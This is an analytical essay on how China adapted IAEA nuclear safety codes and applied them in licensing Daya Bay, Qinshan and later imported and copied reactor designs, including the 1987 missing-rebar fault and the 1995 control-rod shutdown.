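China's design code, HAF 102, has had four editions, each with an IAEA counterpart. The IAEA's *Design for safety of nuclear power plants* (1978), numbered 50-C-D, was the model available for the first edition in 1986. The IAEA's Board approved a revision of that code in June 1988, and China's second edition took effect on 27 July 1991. The third, which Nuclear Engineering International dates to 2004, followed the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), or NS-R-1. The fourth, *Safety regulation for design of nuclear power plant* (2016), came into force on 26 October 2016, the day the NNSA issued it. By then the IAEA had published SSR-2/1 in 2012 and revised it in 2016.

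| IAEA design code | Chinese design code | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50-C-D, 1978 | July 1986 | 8 years |
| 50-C-D (Rev. 1), 1988 | July 1991 | 3 years |
| NS-R-1, 2000 | 2004 | 4 years |
| SSR-2/1, 2012; Rev. 1, 2016 | October 2016 | 4 years from the 2012 edition, less than 1 from the revision |

The eight years at the top overstate the delay, since China did not start drafting until 1982. A better measure is how long the Chinese code matched the IAEA's current edition. The 1988 edition was current for twelve years before NS-R-1 replaced it, and the Chinese code matched it for the last nine. NS-R-1 was also current for twelve years, and the Chinese code matched it for eight. That is a respectable record, given that the government had to translate the text, consult on it and approve it. The Dutch did this in a year, though they had only two power reactors.

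The IAEA origins of the 1991 Chinese regulation are visible in its opening clause, which limits it to land-based, stationary plants with thermal neutron reactors. The IAEA's foreword limits its own programme to "land based stationary plants with thermal neutron reactors". Someone writing rules from scratch for Qinshan and Daya Bay would hardly have thought to exclude floating power stations. The regulation also covers pressure tubes, a feature of Canadian reactors that China had not yet ordered, and pressure suppression systems for boiling water reactors, which China was not building. The guide numbers match too. A footnote to the clause on the ultimate heat sink cites guide HAF 0206, and the IAEA's guide on that subject was 50-SG-D6.

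The code's core requirements have changed very little. The 1991 text lists "reactivity control, residual heat removal and containment of radioactivity" as the three basic safety functions, and Requirement 4 of the IAEA's current SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) sets out the same three. For requirements like this one, China's lag of a few years behind the IAEA made no practical difference.

The 1991 regulation also contained the rule about the broken backup pump, five years before INSAG published its full account of defence in depth. A separate clause made the rule enforceable by requiring the operator to specify, before startup, how long each piece of safety equipment could be out of service. If repairs overran and reliability fell below the required level, the plant had to shut down or go into a safe state. From 1991 at the latest, inspectors could cite a binding text to stop a reactor over a pump that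 was out of service.

China adapted some of the wording. Where acceptance criteria need someone's approval, the regulation names the national nuclear safety authority, and its footnotes refer to Chinese guides. But many duties are not assigned to anyone. English standards tend to put requirements in the passive, so that means of shutdown "shall be provided". Chinese translators could leave out the subject, producing "must provide means of safe shutdown" without specifying who must. People at Daya Bay presumably understood that this meant the operator, but it is an awkward way to write a legal obligation. When the NNSA rewrote the operation code three decades later, it added "the operating organisation" to clauses that lacked a subject.

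The biggest change over the four editions concerns severe accidents, in which the core is badly damaged. The 1991 text advised designers to take them into account "within certain limits". Designers were to identify the most likely sequences of failures and consider changes to the plant, but could use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones required elsewhere in the code. They had to make any change that would improve overall safety with reasonable effort.

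The definition of "accident conditions" at the back of the regulation had a larger effect, because it excluded severe accidents. Designers had to calculate the containment's strength for the pressures and temperatures of accident conditions, but not for those of a core melt. A separate clause said only that they should also consider ways of keeping the containment intact if the core melted.

NS-R-1 already gave more space to preventing severe accidents and limiting their effects. The NNSA's current classification includes core melt under "accident conditions", as one of the "design extension conditions" that go beyond the traditional design basis. A requirement for equipment to cope with accident conditions can therefore now apply to a core melt, even if its wording hasn't changed. Lagging behind the IAEA mattered more here than it did for the three basic functions, because a reactor designed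 under the older definition could comply fully even if its designers had never calculated whether the containment could withstand a core melt.

### Slower revisions

China updated its operation code more slowly. According to the NNSA's November 2021 drafting note for its *Regulations on the Safety of Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, the 2004 edition was modelled on NS-R-2, the IAEA's operation code of 2000. When the IAEA issued a new edition in 2011, the NNSA compared it with its own rule and decided to wait, because the new text drew on experience only up to 2010 and the IAEA would have to revise it again after Fukushima.

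Waiting for the IAEA's revision was sensible, but it took five years, and work on the Chinese text took at least as long again. The revision appeared in 2016. The NNSA spent 2017 comparing texts and began formal work in 2018 with ten background studies. It consulted 29 organisations in August 2020 and received 197 comments. An expert committee reviewed the draft twice, suggesting 75 detailed changes in the first round alone. In November 2021 the draft was still circulating inside the ministry. The new code was in force by 2024, when the syllabus for safety engineers listed it under its new title.

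Chinese plants operated under a regulation modelled on an IAEA code from 2000. It had no chapter on managing the ageing of equipment or on extending a plant's licence, although the reactor at Qinshan was approaching the end of its original licence. The NNSA filled such gaps with "technical policies", usually marked as trial versions. These let it act quickly, but they rank below a HAF regulation, so a plant would have had stronger grounds for objecting to a policy than to the regulation.

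The quality assurance rule has lasted longest. The National Nuclear Safety Administration's *Nuclear power plant safety requirements for quality assurance* (1991), now HAF 003, took effect on the same day as the second design code. It covers the control of documents, design, purchasing, manufacture, inspection, faulty parts, records and audits. The consultancy Cisema, in *China Signals Nuclear Market Expansion with HAF003 QA Reform* (2026), reported that the environment ministry's nuclear safety department had announced the start of a revision on 18 March 2026, when the rule had been in force for 34 years and eight months.

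The IAEA reissued its quality assurance code in 1988 and later absorbed the subject into standards on "management systems", which treat quality as part of how an organisation is led. China followed by adding a ministry regulation on management systems, which covers leadership and safety culture, while keeping its older quality assurance regulation, HAF 003. The 2024 syllabus lists both. It also refers engineers to a separate trial document for the mechanisms meant to prevent falsified records, which is a central purpose of quality assurance.

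A quality assurance rule goes out of date more slowly than a design code, because checking a supplier's certificates is much the same job now as in 1991. Even so, this rule dates from a time when China had no nuclear plant in commercial operation, and it now applies to the whole fleet and the factories that supply a large construction programme. According to Cisema, the ministry wants the new version to connect all stages of a plant's life and address known weak points, but it had not specified any new requirements when the revision began. Cisema interprets the revision as preparation for a more complex industry rather than a response to failures, citing the fleet's clean safety record in 2025. However, Cisema sells advice on complying with such rules, and a good year for reactor operation is weak evidence about paperwork in the factories.

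### Was copying a mistake?

The IAEA intended governments to copy its codes. According to the 1988 foreword, it presented them so that a state could make them "directly applicable to activities under its jurisdiction", as the Netherlands did. China's alternatives were worse. Writing its own code would have meant inventing requirements for large reactors that no Chinese engineer had operated. Adopting the French rules would have been awkward once China bought from another supplier, which it soon did. The IAEA's text was not tied to any seller and had been through several rounds of international review. It also covered subjects that a country new to nuclear power might put off, such as designing plants for safe dismantling.

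Copying the IAEA codes was also fast. The NNSA issued its first four regulations 21 months after it was founded. The likely alternative was to keep building nuclear plants without any regulations.

One objection to adopting IAEA codes is that China gained rules faster than it trained people to apply them. A translated regulation can require an analysis that the regulator is unable to check. For example, the 1991 design code called for probabilistic safety assessment "when necessary". This method estimates how often a core would melt from the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators, and doing it well takes years of data and trained staff. The NNSA issued a trial policy on using the method in 2010, 19 years after the code.

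That same year, IAEA experts visited Beijing to peer-review China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (IAEA, 2010) found that the regulatory framework was comprehensive and based on IAEA standards, but that the NNSA needed to strengthen its ability to check safety analyses independently. This suggests that, 24 years after the first regulations, China's rules were much more developed than its capacity to enforce them.

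The rules' lack of detail caused trouble, as did a lack of staff. In their drafting note for *Modifications to Nuclear Power Plants*, the environment ministry's technical experts at the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center reviewed how the operation code and its 1994 annex had worked in practice. They considered the rules sound. But as the fleet grew and modifications multiplied, operators and regional inspectors had no detailed criteria for deciding which changes were important to safety, and the treatment of temporary changes was vague. An inspector might know that important modifications needed approval but not whether replacing a pump counted as one.

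China adopted the general requirements quickly but was slow to supply the guides, criteria and reviewers needed to apply them. This is a stronger criticism than saying the rules were too demanding, because a less demanding domestic code would have required less analysis and made the shortage of analysts harder to see. The delay could lead to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, since operators and inspectors who cannot apply a rule in detail may settle for paperwork that appears to satisfy it.

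The rewriting of the operation code suggests that the NNSA has since come to rely less on translating IAEA codes. It started from the 2004 Chinese text and drew on the IAEA's 2016 edition for new requirements. It took the use of risk estimates in regulatory decisions from American practice, and adapted the idea of a "safety basis", the set of documents that defines what a plant's licence depends on, from American and IAEA definitions. It also kept a 1994 Chinese rule requiring operators to find the root cause of certain emergency shutdowns before restarting the reactor, although restarting first and investigating later would be more profitable.

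The NNSA also wrote that it had adopted the new IAEA requirements that suited China's national conditions. That could mean it left out provisions that made no sense in Chinese law, or ones that the industry found too expensive. The drafting note describes at length what the NNSA added and changed, but does not list any IAEA requirement that it rejected.

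## How were the standards applied at Daya Bay?

Daya Bay was the first large plant to go through China's new licensing system. The State Council's regulation of October 1986 gave the NNSA power to issue and revoke licences and made it responsible for supervising safety independently. By then China had chosen the site, the supplier and the reactor, and the parties had signed the contracts five weeks earlier. The NNSA could still refuse to let the company build the plant, load fuel or run it, but a refusal would have cost far more than in 1982.

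### Four approvals

An applicant needs the NNSA's approval at four points under the procedure described in *The National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998), the Chinese Government's first report under the treaty.

| Approval | Main document | What the NNSA decides |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Feasibility study | Whether the site is suitable and an emergency plan could work there |
| Construction permit | Preliminary safety analysis report, twelve months before the first concrete | Whether a plant built to this design would be safe |
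| Fuel loading | Final safety analysis report, twelve months before loading | Whether the builders followed the approved design and kept complete quality records |
| Operating licence | Revised final report, twelve months after the first trial at full power | Whether the trial results match the design |

The three safety analysis reports are successive versions of one document. The preliminary version describes the plant as designed, the final version describes it as built, and the revised version adds measurements from the trial run. The emergency plan is due six months before fuel loading, and the reactor operators' certificates are due one month before. The NNSA consults other ministries, the provincial government and its own advisory committee before it decides.

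Under this timetable, a reactor runs for about a year on its fuel-loading approval before the NNSA rules on the operating licence. By then the fuel is radioactive and the owner needs to sell electricity to repay its loans. Fuel loading is therefore the last stage at which the regulator can refuse approval fairly easily.

China chose the Daya Bay site in 1982, but the NNSA did not issue its siting regulation until July 1986. When legislators from Hong Kong asked about this, Chinese officials replied that the regulation set out what to consider and achieve at a chosen site, not which site to choose. Groundwater, for example, did not rule out a site, but the builders had to keep it from becoming contaminated. This reply was incomplete, because the Chinese Government also says that a site is unsuitable if no practical measure can meet the limits on risk to the population. A siting review should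 therefore be able to end in refusal, which at Daya Bay would have meant undoing years of negotiation.

The construction stage was also rushed. Chinese officials said that EDF would compile the detailed safety analysis report after the contracts were signed. The builders poured the first concrete ten and a half months after the signing, so the NNSA cannot have had the full twelve months with that report. It had at least prepared by enacting provisional assessment rules for Daya Bay, which had the same principles and procedure as the general regulation the State Council issued later.

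### An American format for a French reactor

The NNSA asked the Guangdong Nuclear Power Joint Venture Company (GNPJVC), which owned the plant, to write its safety analysis reports in the format of Regulatory Guide 1.70, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to what such reports should contain. The guide had seventeen chapters, including ones on the site, the reactor, the cooling system, radioactive waste, accident analysis and quality assurance. An eighteenth, on human factors, was added after the Three Mile Island accident. Where the guide cited American rules, the company could substitute French ones.

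An American format was a sensible choice for a regulator with no experience of large reactors. The US commission had also published a *Standard Review Plan* of some 2,200 pages for its own staff. The plan set out which unit should review each chapter of an applicant's report, what to examine, and what to accept. The NNSA's assessors studied it and meant to use it as their technical basis. The IAEA's codes gave much less detail on how to check a supplier's evidence.

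The format also suited the reactor, since Framatome had developed its designs from Westinghouse's, and it would have let the NNSA compare Daya Bay chapter by chapter with a later plant from another country. The result was a French design described under American headings, and the company had to show that the French rules behind the design met China's.

A review plan can ensure that reviewers ask about the emergency pumps, but it is less useful for judging whether the supplier's answer is correct.

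### The French advisers

The NNSA turned for help to France's Institute for Nuclear Safety and Protection (IPSN), which did technical safety reviews for the French authorities. In 1986 the NNSA signed a letter of intent with the French regulator, and by 1989 the IPSN was advising it on Daya Bay. The NNSA expected to use the institute's "more mature and advanced methods and experience". France had 47 reactors at the time, so its reviewers had seen most of Daya Bay's systems many times.

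The NNSA had its own team of about 120 people, drawn from the production, research and design departments of the nuclear and electrical industries. Most had more than twenty years' experience, but China had no nuclear power station in operation, so none of them could have learned by regulating one there. They also came from the industries the NNSA was supposed to regulate. The NNSA vouched for them by citing their qualifications, "serious working style" and sense of responsibility, which is a weaker safeguard than a rule on conflicts of interest.

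The plant's future staff had more practical preparation. CLP's managing director told The Standard that the authorities had sent people to the United States for nuclear training at about US$260,000 each. An inspector who knows much less about a plant than its operator may have to take the operator's word on difficult points.

The NNSA could check whether a report was complete and whether the builders were following the approved drawings, but it probably relied on French advice to judge the harder calculations. That advice was well informed, but it was not really a second opinion, because the French safety authorities had already approved the altered design in 1984. If they had overlooked an error then, they could easily have overlooked it again. Advice from another country's regulator would have been more independent, but also slower and less familiar with the design.

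### A million signatures

Public opposition in Hong Kong brought scrutiny that neither the IAEA's codes nor the Chinese regulations provided. After Chernobyl, a coalition of campaigners in the territory, which had about 5.5 million people, collected 1.04 million signatures against the plant. On 20 August 1986 they gave the petition to Li Hou, deputy director of the Chinese government's Hong Kong and Macau Affairs Office. According to the Hong Kong Government's *A round-up of media reports and commentaries* (1986), Li said that China understood their concern and would adopt measures to ensure safe operation. He did not stay to discuss the plant with them. Jiang Xinxiong, the minister of nuclear industry, rejected the petition, according to the South China Morning Post's *Daya bay born into controversy*.

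The campaigners then asked for a six-month delay in signing the contracts, according to another Hong Kong Government press summary (1986), but they did not get it. Britain's Department of Industry (1986) noted that part of the anxiety was about how China would take account of Hong Kong's views after taking over the territory in 1997.

Hong Kong's legislators were more cautious. In August they sent three fact-finding delegations, one to France and Austria, one to the United States and one to Japan. The Hong Kong Legislative Council (1986) said they had "no pre-conceived idea" about whether the project should go ahead. In their report, published on 30 August, they made thirty observations to China and the company on design, accidents, training and public information, and nine to the Hong Kong government and CLP's investment company. They accepted that the decision to build was China's. According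 to the Hong Kong Government (1986), the Hong Kong press reported that the delegates also wanted an agreement allowing Hong Kong to monitor the plant's operation closely.

At China's invitation, delegates visited Beijing from 17 to 21 September to discuss their findings. Their first aim, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report on the Visit of the Members of the Legislative Council Delegations* (1986), was to convey the public's concern to the Chinese government. Officials promised to accept any observation that would make the plant safer and was technically and economically viable. They said the company would set up a public relations section and was prepared to publish short quarterly progress reports, and that the ministry would advise it to publish the safety analysis report "in due course". In response to the idea of an independent inspectorate, they said the NNSA already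 filled that role and would have resident inspectors on the site.

The parties signed the contracts two days after the visit ended, so the legislators had probably come too late to affect whether China built the plant or what it bought. They did obtain public promises about how the company would behave, and Hong Kong's newspapers could hold the company to them. However, the company had promised only regular news of progress and had not said how soon it would announce a mistake.

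### The missing steel

The contractor, HCCM, made an error within six weeks of pouring the first concrete. A reactor building stands on a raft, a thick slab of reinforced concrete, which HCCM was casting in five layers at Daya Bay. Steel rods called starter bars run up at an angle from the lowest layer into the containment wall and help tie the two together. The drawings for unit 1 required 576 of them, but HCCM misread the drawings and put in 260, leaving out 316. Zan Yunlong, the company's general manager, described the omission to visiting engineers in a briefing, *Position of The Treatment of Non-conformance of Omitted Starter Rebars* (Zan, 1987), and admitted that such a fault should not have happened at this "early and relatively simple stage" of construction.

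HCCM finished the first layer on 11 September 1987. Three days later, with steel already going in for the second layer, staff of HCCM and the company noticed that the starter bars were not spaced as the drawings required. Work on the raft stopped, and the news then spread slowly.

| Date in 1987 | Who learned of the fault |
|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Staff of the company and the contractor |
| 21 September | The Chinese authorities |
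| 24 September | The company's executive committee |
| 26 September | The Hong Kong government |
| 29 September | The company's board and shareholders |
| 8 October | The convenor of the Hong Kong legislators' group |
| 9 October | The public |

Most of the early dates come from GNPJVC's *Implementation of Technical Solution for Non-conformance of Omitted Starter Rebars* (1987), a memorandum to the company's directors. The Hong Kong Government's *A round-up of media reports and commentaries* (1987) covers the last two dates. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO, 1987) explained the gap between those two in a restricted note, which said that Hong Kong's government had delayed its statement because the company did not want to announce anything until it had found a technical solution. The NNSA told the company orally on 8 October that it had no objection to the proposed repair, and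 the public heard about the fault the next day.

Mark Clifford (2011), in *A nuclear industry wake-up call*, wrote that the problem became public only because CLP insisted. The British note supports him on the company's reluctance but does not mention who overcame it. His account needs some caution because he also wrote that workers discovered the omission after the containment was built, but they had finished only the first layer of the foundation by then.

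Official figures could make the fault look smaller than it was. On 30 October a British minister told Parliament that 316 of more than 14,500 bars were missing, or about 2 per cent, according to Hansard (1987), the parliamentary record. But the 14,500 included every kind of bar in the layer, and 55 per cent of the starter bars were missing. The FCO's restricted note contained both figures.

EDF, which had designed the raft, proposed placing the missing bars in the second layer and adding about ten tonnes of steel to make them as effective as in the original design. One alternative was to raise the whole reactor building by 1.2 metres, but GNPJVC (1987) objected that the surrounding buildings would then also have to be raised or modified.

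The company also had to confirm that nothing else was missing under the concrete. Its quality assurance staff reviewed delivery orders, inspection records and photographs. These included a complete check of three layers of bars in one quarter of the raft's outer ring (GNPJVC, 1987). The evidence was reasonable, but some of it came from the same inspection system under which 316 bars had gone missing during five weeks of concreting.

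The NNSA confirmed its consent to EDF's repair in writing on 16 October, before the head of EDF's engineering and construction division endorsed the solution on 29 October. Holding back the next layer of concrete had been the company's own policy. The NNSA reviewed a remedy that the designer had written, and there is no sign that it asked for anything more.

Work resumed on 7 November, after more than fifty days. That day Shi Guangchang, a deputy director of the NNSA, told reporters in Beijing that the regulator considered the incident serious but technically correctable. A Hong Kong newspaper put the company's losses at US$54 million, according to the Hong Kong Government (1987). The Hong Kong government explained in a letter to the legislators that it had wanted to know that the repair would restore the original strength and that the company had investigated the causes (Hong Kong Government,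 1987). According to the FCO (1987), the company's report satisfied the government. The legislators' group had advised against restarting, and one member, Conrad Lam, resigned from it.

Stephen Cheong, another legislator, argued that the episode proved the company's quality control worked, because it had caught the problem early. He had a point, since the company and its contractor found the fault themselves, stopped work and told the authorities within a week, though concealing it would have been much cheaper. But the NNSA's inspectors, whose job under the 1986 regulation was to check that builders followed the approved design, did not find the fault. The costly halt also does not establish that the company had internalised the standards, because EDF had to stand by its design and people in Hong Kong were watching the project.

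### The slow control rods

Unit 1 began supplying electricity on 31 August 1993 and unit 2 on 7 February 1994. The plant shut down thirteen times in its first year, according to the trade publication Power Technology. In early 1995, control rods in one of the reactors failed a test of how fast they dropped.

The control rods fall through guide tubes into the core under their own weight. The accident calculations in the safety analysis report depend on the rods arriving within a set time, because fission continues to heat the fuel until they do. Rods that fall too slowly may still stop the reactor safely, but nobody can rely on those calculations until engineers have corrected the fault or redone the analysis.

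The rods failed the test twice. Power Technology traces the fault to a new design of guide tube and adds that no other Framatome plant had the problem. France's long series of similar reactors did not guarantee that a part Framatome had changed would work, and a regulator relying on French experience was poorly placed to catch such a fault by reviewing documents.

The plant's own testing caught it instead. According to The Moscow Times' *China Closes Reactor*, a senior technician told the press about it the day before the reactor was due to shut, and said the reactor would be out of service for up to six weeks. This disclosure came much faster than the one in 1987. By May, however, a British member of Parliament was asking about an "indefinite shutdown". The minister gave no reason for the shutdown, and replied only that Hong Kong's government had no part in running the plant but was "being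 kept informed of developments" (Hansard, 1995).

According to the Chinese Government's 1998 report, unit 1 lost 35.7 per cent of its possible output in 1995 to unplanned causes, equivalent to 130 days at full power, while unit 2 lost 2 per cent. The report gives no cause, but the control rods are the obvious explanation for most of the loss. A Hong Kong newspaper headline of 19 May 1995, listed in an HKU Libraries index, put the losses from the shutdown at $780 million, presumably Hong Kong dollars (about US$100 million).

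It is unclear what the NNSA required. China's 1991 rule on out-of-service safety equipment may already have obliged the operator to shut the reactor down without a special order. The pressure on Framatome came at least partly from China as a customer. According to Power Technology, Framatome agreed to change parts of the mechanism, and the Chinese made sure the problem was solved before they signed the contracts for Ling'ao, the next French-designed plant. Framatome's share of that order was worth an estimated US$1.3 billion, which gave the buyer more influence over Framatome than the NNSA could have had.

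The shutdown is still fairly good evidence that the plant followed its safety rules when doing so was expensive. A test found a fault that was not interrupting production, and the plant gave up months of output to correct it. But Framatome and EDF were closely involved in 1995 and had their own reputations to protect. By the time of the 2010 fuel leak, Chinese staff had far more experience of running the plant themselves.

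### Qinshan 1

When construction began at Qinshan 1, China's home-designed plant, the NNSA had neither the rules nor the foreign regulator's prior approval that it could rely on at Daya Bay. Engineers had spent eight years on research and design before the government approved the feasibility report, according to Ouyang Yu, the plant's chief designer. Builders started on the reactor building on 21 March 1985, five months after the government created the NNSA and sixteen months before the NNSA issued its first regulations.

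The designers consulted foreign rules, tested the physics of the core in a purpose-built low-power reactor, and built a full-scale section of the containment to measure its strength. Chinese experts reviewed the finished design, and foreign manufacturers checked the calculations for some important equipment. When its regulations came into force, the NNSA went back and reviewed the plant against them, according to the Chinese Government.

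By then the NNSA could demand few changes to Qinshan's basic design, because a different site, a larger containment or a third cooling loop would have meant demolishing what was already built. It still had some power because the plant did not start generating until December 1991. It could ask for more analysis, extra tests, better procedures and trained operators, and withhold approval to load fuel until it got them.

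In one respect, Chinese reviewers had to do more at Qinshan than at Daya Bay, because no foreign authority had approved Qinshan's design. *Audit Calculations of Control Rod Ejection Accidents for Qinshang Nuclear Power Station* is an example of this work. It covers an accident in which the pressure in the reactor blows a control rod out of the core and the power surges. The analysts used two computer programs, RETRAN02 for the flow of heat and water and FRAPT6 for the fuel rods. They modeled the reactor at zero and full power, at the beginning and end of a fuel cycle, and all four cases met the safety criteria. China could therefore recheck at least some accident calculations itself, although it used American programs to do so.

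Retrospective review still had limits in 1998. In a report that year, the Chinese Government stated that Daya Bay and Qinshan had both incorporated the lessons of Three Mile Island, where the operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel and misjudged it. Yet the report listed a water-level meter for Qinshan's vessel as a planned improvement, more than six years after the reactor began running.

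Qinshan, the home-designed plant, at first did better on output than the imported plant at Daya Bay. In 1995 it was available for 86.8 per cent of its potential output, compared with 81.5 per cent for Daya Bay's unit 2 and 49 per cent for unit 1. These figures are weak evidence of the quality of Qinshan's design or regulation, since a reactor can run steadily with an unnoticed fault. In 1998 damage inside the reactor put Qinshan out of action.

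The NNSA got another chance to ask for improvements when Qinshan approached the end of its thirty-year design life. The IAEA reviewed the preparations for running the plant longer, and in 2017 its experts found that Qinshan had addressed "most of the areas" recommended by the agency's standards and was working on the rest (World Nuclear News, *Long-term operation of China's oldest reactor assessed*). In 2021 the environment ministry, which by then included the NNSA, extended the operating licence to July 2041 (Dalton, 2021, *Country's Oldest Commercial Reactor Gets Licence Extension To 2041*).

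## What happened when China bought and copied several foreign designs?

China went back to Framatome for its next imported plant, Ling Ao, which stands beside Daya Bay and uses the same M310 reactor. It then bought from Canada, Russia and the United States, and later bought a newer model from France. Most of the dates and outputs below come from *AP1000 in China*, 2009 slides by Hu Liguang of the NNSA.

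| Plant | Design | Seller's country | Units and output | First concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling Ao | M310 | France | 2 × 990 MW | May 1997 |
| Qinshan III | CANDU | Canada | 2 × 700 MW | June 1998 |
| Tianwan | VVER | Russia | 2 × 1,060 MW | October 1999 |
| Sanmen and Haiyang | AP1000 | United States | 4 × 1,250 MW | March 2009 (Sanmen) |
| Taishan | EPR | France | 2 × 1,750 MW | Late 2009 |

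China chose several designs more for diplomatic reasons than for engineering ones. *Effective Nuclear Advocacy in China* (2008), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing to Washington, reported that China had held only one open competition for a reactor. Westinghouse won it with the AP1000, and China then bought from both losing bidders, France and Russia, without a competition. Hu called the resulting mix of technologies "hard to integrate" and listed American, French and Russian engineering codes in use side by side.

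### What comes with a reactor

A reactor's design reflects its designers' judgement about which accidents matter most. In a pressurised water reactor, the cooling water also sustains the chain reaction by slowing the neutrons down. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, fission stops and only decay heat remains. The Canadian CANDU keeps its coolant in several hundred pressure tubes and slows its neutrons with heavy water in a separate tank. If the coolant boils away, the heavy water remains and the reaction briefly speeds up. Canadian designers therefore gave the CANDU two independent fast shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the core and another that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. A Chinese reviewer trained on Daya Bay's pressurised water reactors would have had to learn to check whether the second system could act in time if the first failed.

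After an accident at an older plant such as Daya Bay, pumps and diesel generators have to start. The AP1000 relies instead on "passive" systems, which move water by gravity and natural circulation, so a reviewer focuses less on the generators and more on whether a few valves will open.

Imported plants keep their home country's industrial codes, so an inspector who moved from Ling Ao to Sanmen had to judge welds by American rules instead of French ones. Checking a supplier's accident calculations also requires computer programs suited to the design, which usually belong to the supplier or its government.

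At first the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) had no part in choosing reactors and reviewed whatever the government had bought. Its *Safety Review Progress and Status of AP1000 in China* (2009) acknowledged that correcting mismatches between China's requirements and those of the supplier's country after a purchase could be expensive. By then the NNSA was telling Chinese buyers to write national safety requirements into the commercial contract, along with terms for equipment inspection, shared software and training. It also sent observers to the negotiations or gave the buyer its conditions in advance.

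The NNSA became wary of untried parts at Tianwan, where some of the Russian equipment was of a kind nobody had made before and caused problems. It then required foreign suppliers to prove that they had already built a component successfully in another country, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Building Indigenous Nuclear Plant Construction Capacity, Edging Out Westinghouse* (2008). The embassy's information came from Westinghouse, which had to comply with the rule. If this account is right, the NNSA based the rule on its own experience rather than on an IAEA text. The rule was a poor fit for China's next purchase, the AP1000, because nobody had built one anywhere.

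### Borrowing the American review

China chose the AP1000 for four reactors on 16 December 2006. The deal included technology transfer, and World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse chosen by China* valued it at about $8 billion. The next day, the NNSA asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for talks on cooperation.

Janice Dunn Lee, who ran the NRC's international office, went to Beijing six weeks later. *Dunn Lee and Holahan Trip Report* (2007) lists a page of requests from the NNSA, which wanted every NRC document relevant to approving the design, the NRC's computer programs for accident analysis, and American comments on its safety evaluations. It also asked for training placements of three to six months and for NRC experts to join its inspections.

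The NRC had its own reasons to agree, since it had received no applications for new reactors between 1979 and 2007, and China would be building AP1000s well before any American utility. In Dunn Lee's *Proposed Plan for Cooperation with China on the AP1000* (2007), NRC staff expected to learn little from Chinese reviews of matters the NRC had already settled, and to gain most from joining factory inspections. The two regulators signed a memorandum in May 2007 (NRC 2007), and American staff gave the first course in China that August. NNSA staff later spent six months at a time in NRC offices, and the NRC planned to post its own staff to the NNSA's Shanghai office and the Chinese construction sites.

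The computer programs were harder to get because other parts of the US government had to approve their release. China's NNSA joined the NRC's programmes for sharing them only in 2009. The NRC's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2010-0290* (2011), an index of released records, lists a memorandum on the research agreement dated December 2009, nine months after the NNSA approved construction.

The owners of Sanmen applied for a construction permit on 25 February 2008. The NNSA's reviewers sent 1,572 questions in May and another 698 in October, and two meetings with the designers produced 932 "action sheets" of points to settle. An expert committee met in March 2009, and the NNSA issued the permit on the 26th. Builders began pouring concrete three days later, in the month the owners had aimed for. The permit came at least thirteen months after the safety report arrived, so the reviewers had the full twelve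 months China's procedure called for, which they cannot have had at Daya Bay.

A little over six weeks before the permit, National Nuclear Safety Administration officials told the NRC in Washington that their reviewers still did not have time to read all the documents carefully, and that the documents were all in English. Some questions had gone through several rounds without progress. The reviewers had done no check calculations "due to lack of tools". The officials nevertheless said they saw no big issue that would stop the permit from being issued on schedule. Approval by the builder's date under these conditions is evidence that the regulator lacked real power, though the officials' frankness about their shortcomings counts in their favour.

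Hu listed the "squib valves" among the expert committee's 31 opinions. An explosive charge opens these valves to let cooling water reach the core, and the committee wanted an analysis of how they might fail. The permit gave the owners a year to supply that analysis and a testing programme, so construction was under way before the valves had been proven. The committee also wanted an evaluation of the new structure of the shield building, which surrounds the containment. In October 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse that it had not shown that parts of this building could bear their design loads.

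John Tappert, an NRC official, noted in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2010) that the NNSA's review "relies on the work done by the NRC". This was sensible because the NRC had spent years on the design, but its review was not finished. Sanmen's safety report followed a revised version of the AP1000 that the NRC was still examining. The NRC approved the amended design only in December 2011, when Sanmen had been under construction for more than two and a half years. The NNSA planned to follow the American review and keep the Chinese plants as close as possible to the American ones.

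At Daya Bay, the NNSA's French advisers could draw on experience with dozens of similar reactors, but no AP1000 had operated anywhere before Sanmen 1 entered service in 2018, about five years late. Tappert called China the "proving ground" for the technology. Taishan 1, the first EPR to enter service, suffered fuel damage in 2021. China's regulator had to deal with both designs' early faults before the regulators in the sellers' countries did.

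### From the M310 to the CPR-1000

While the government was buying new designs, the company behind Daya Bay was copying the French reactors there and at Ling Ao. The company, China Guangdong Nuclear Power (now China General Nuclear, or CGN), called its version the CPR-1000. Gavin Liu of Westinghouse told American diplomats that neither contract had a specific clause transferring the technology. CGN had instead learned to reproduce the plants through separate deals with the French for software and training. China also practised by building Qinshan II, a pair of 650-megawatt reactors with two cooling loops each, compared with three at Daya Bay.

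Liu described the CPR-1000 as "basically a carbon copy" with a new control system and some minor improvements. The new control system mattered because digital instruments can show operators the state of the reactor much more clearly, which would have helped at Three Mile Island. They also introduce a new kind of fault, in which one software error can disable several channels at once. Electrical output rose from 984 megawatts at Daya Bay to 1,080, mostly because of a more efficient turbine, while the reactor's heat output hardly changed.

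CGN began building the first CPR-1000 at Ling Ao in December 2005. By August 2008, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing, China had chosen the design for 22 reactors at seven sites. The embassy's count includes two reactors at Qinshan that Hu listed as a separate 650-megawatt design, but the French line was dominant even without them.

China favored the CPR-1000 mostly because it was faster to build and less expensive. China wanted 40 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2020 and had 9. Chinese factories could make most of the CPR-1000's parts, and three of them were expanding to forge reactor vessels. Froggatt and Tuffield's *Chinese Nuclear Power Development at Home and Abroad* (2012) puts the CPR-1000's cost at $1,800 per kilowatt, against $2,300–2,600 for the AP1000. For a 1,080-megawatt reactor, that is a difference of $540 million to $860 million. Local officials also had reason to want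 quick construction, because their superiors judged them partly on reducing air pollution.

There was also a safety argument for repeating designs. The NNSA had 42 people at its headquarters and about 170 at its main technical centre, and they could review twenty similar reactors far more thoroughly than twenty different ones. Operators could also pass on what they learned from one plant to the next. After Tianwan, the NNSA favoured adopting new technology slowly. But identical reactors share defects, including any the regulator missed in its first review.

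### How dangerous was the copy?

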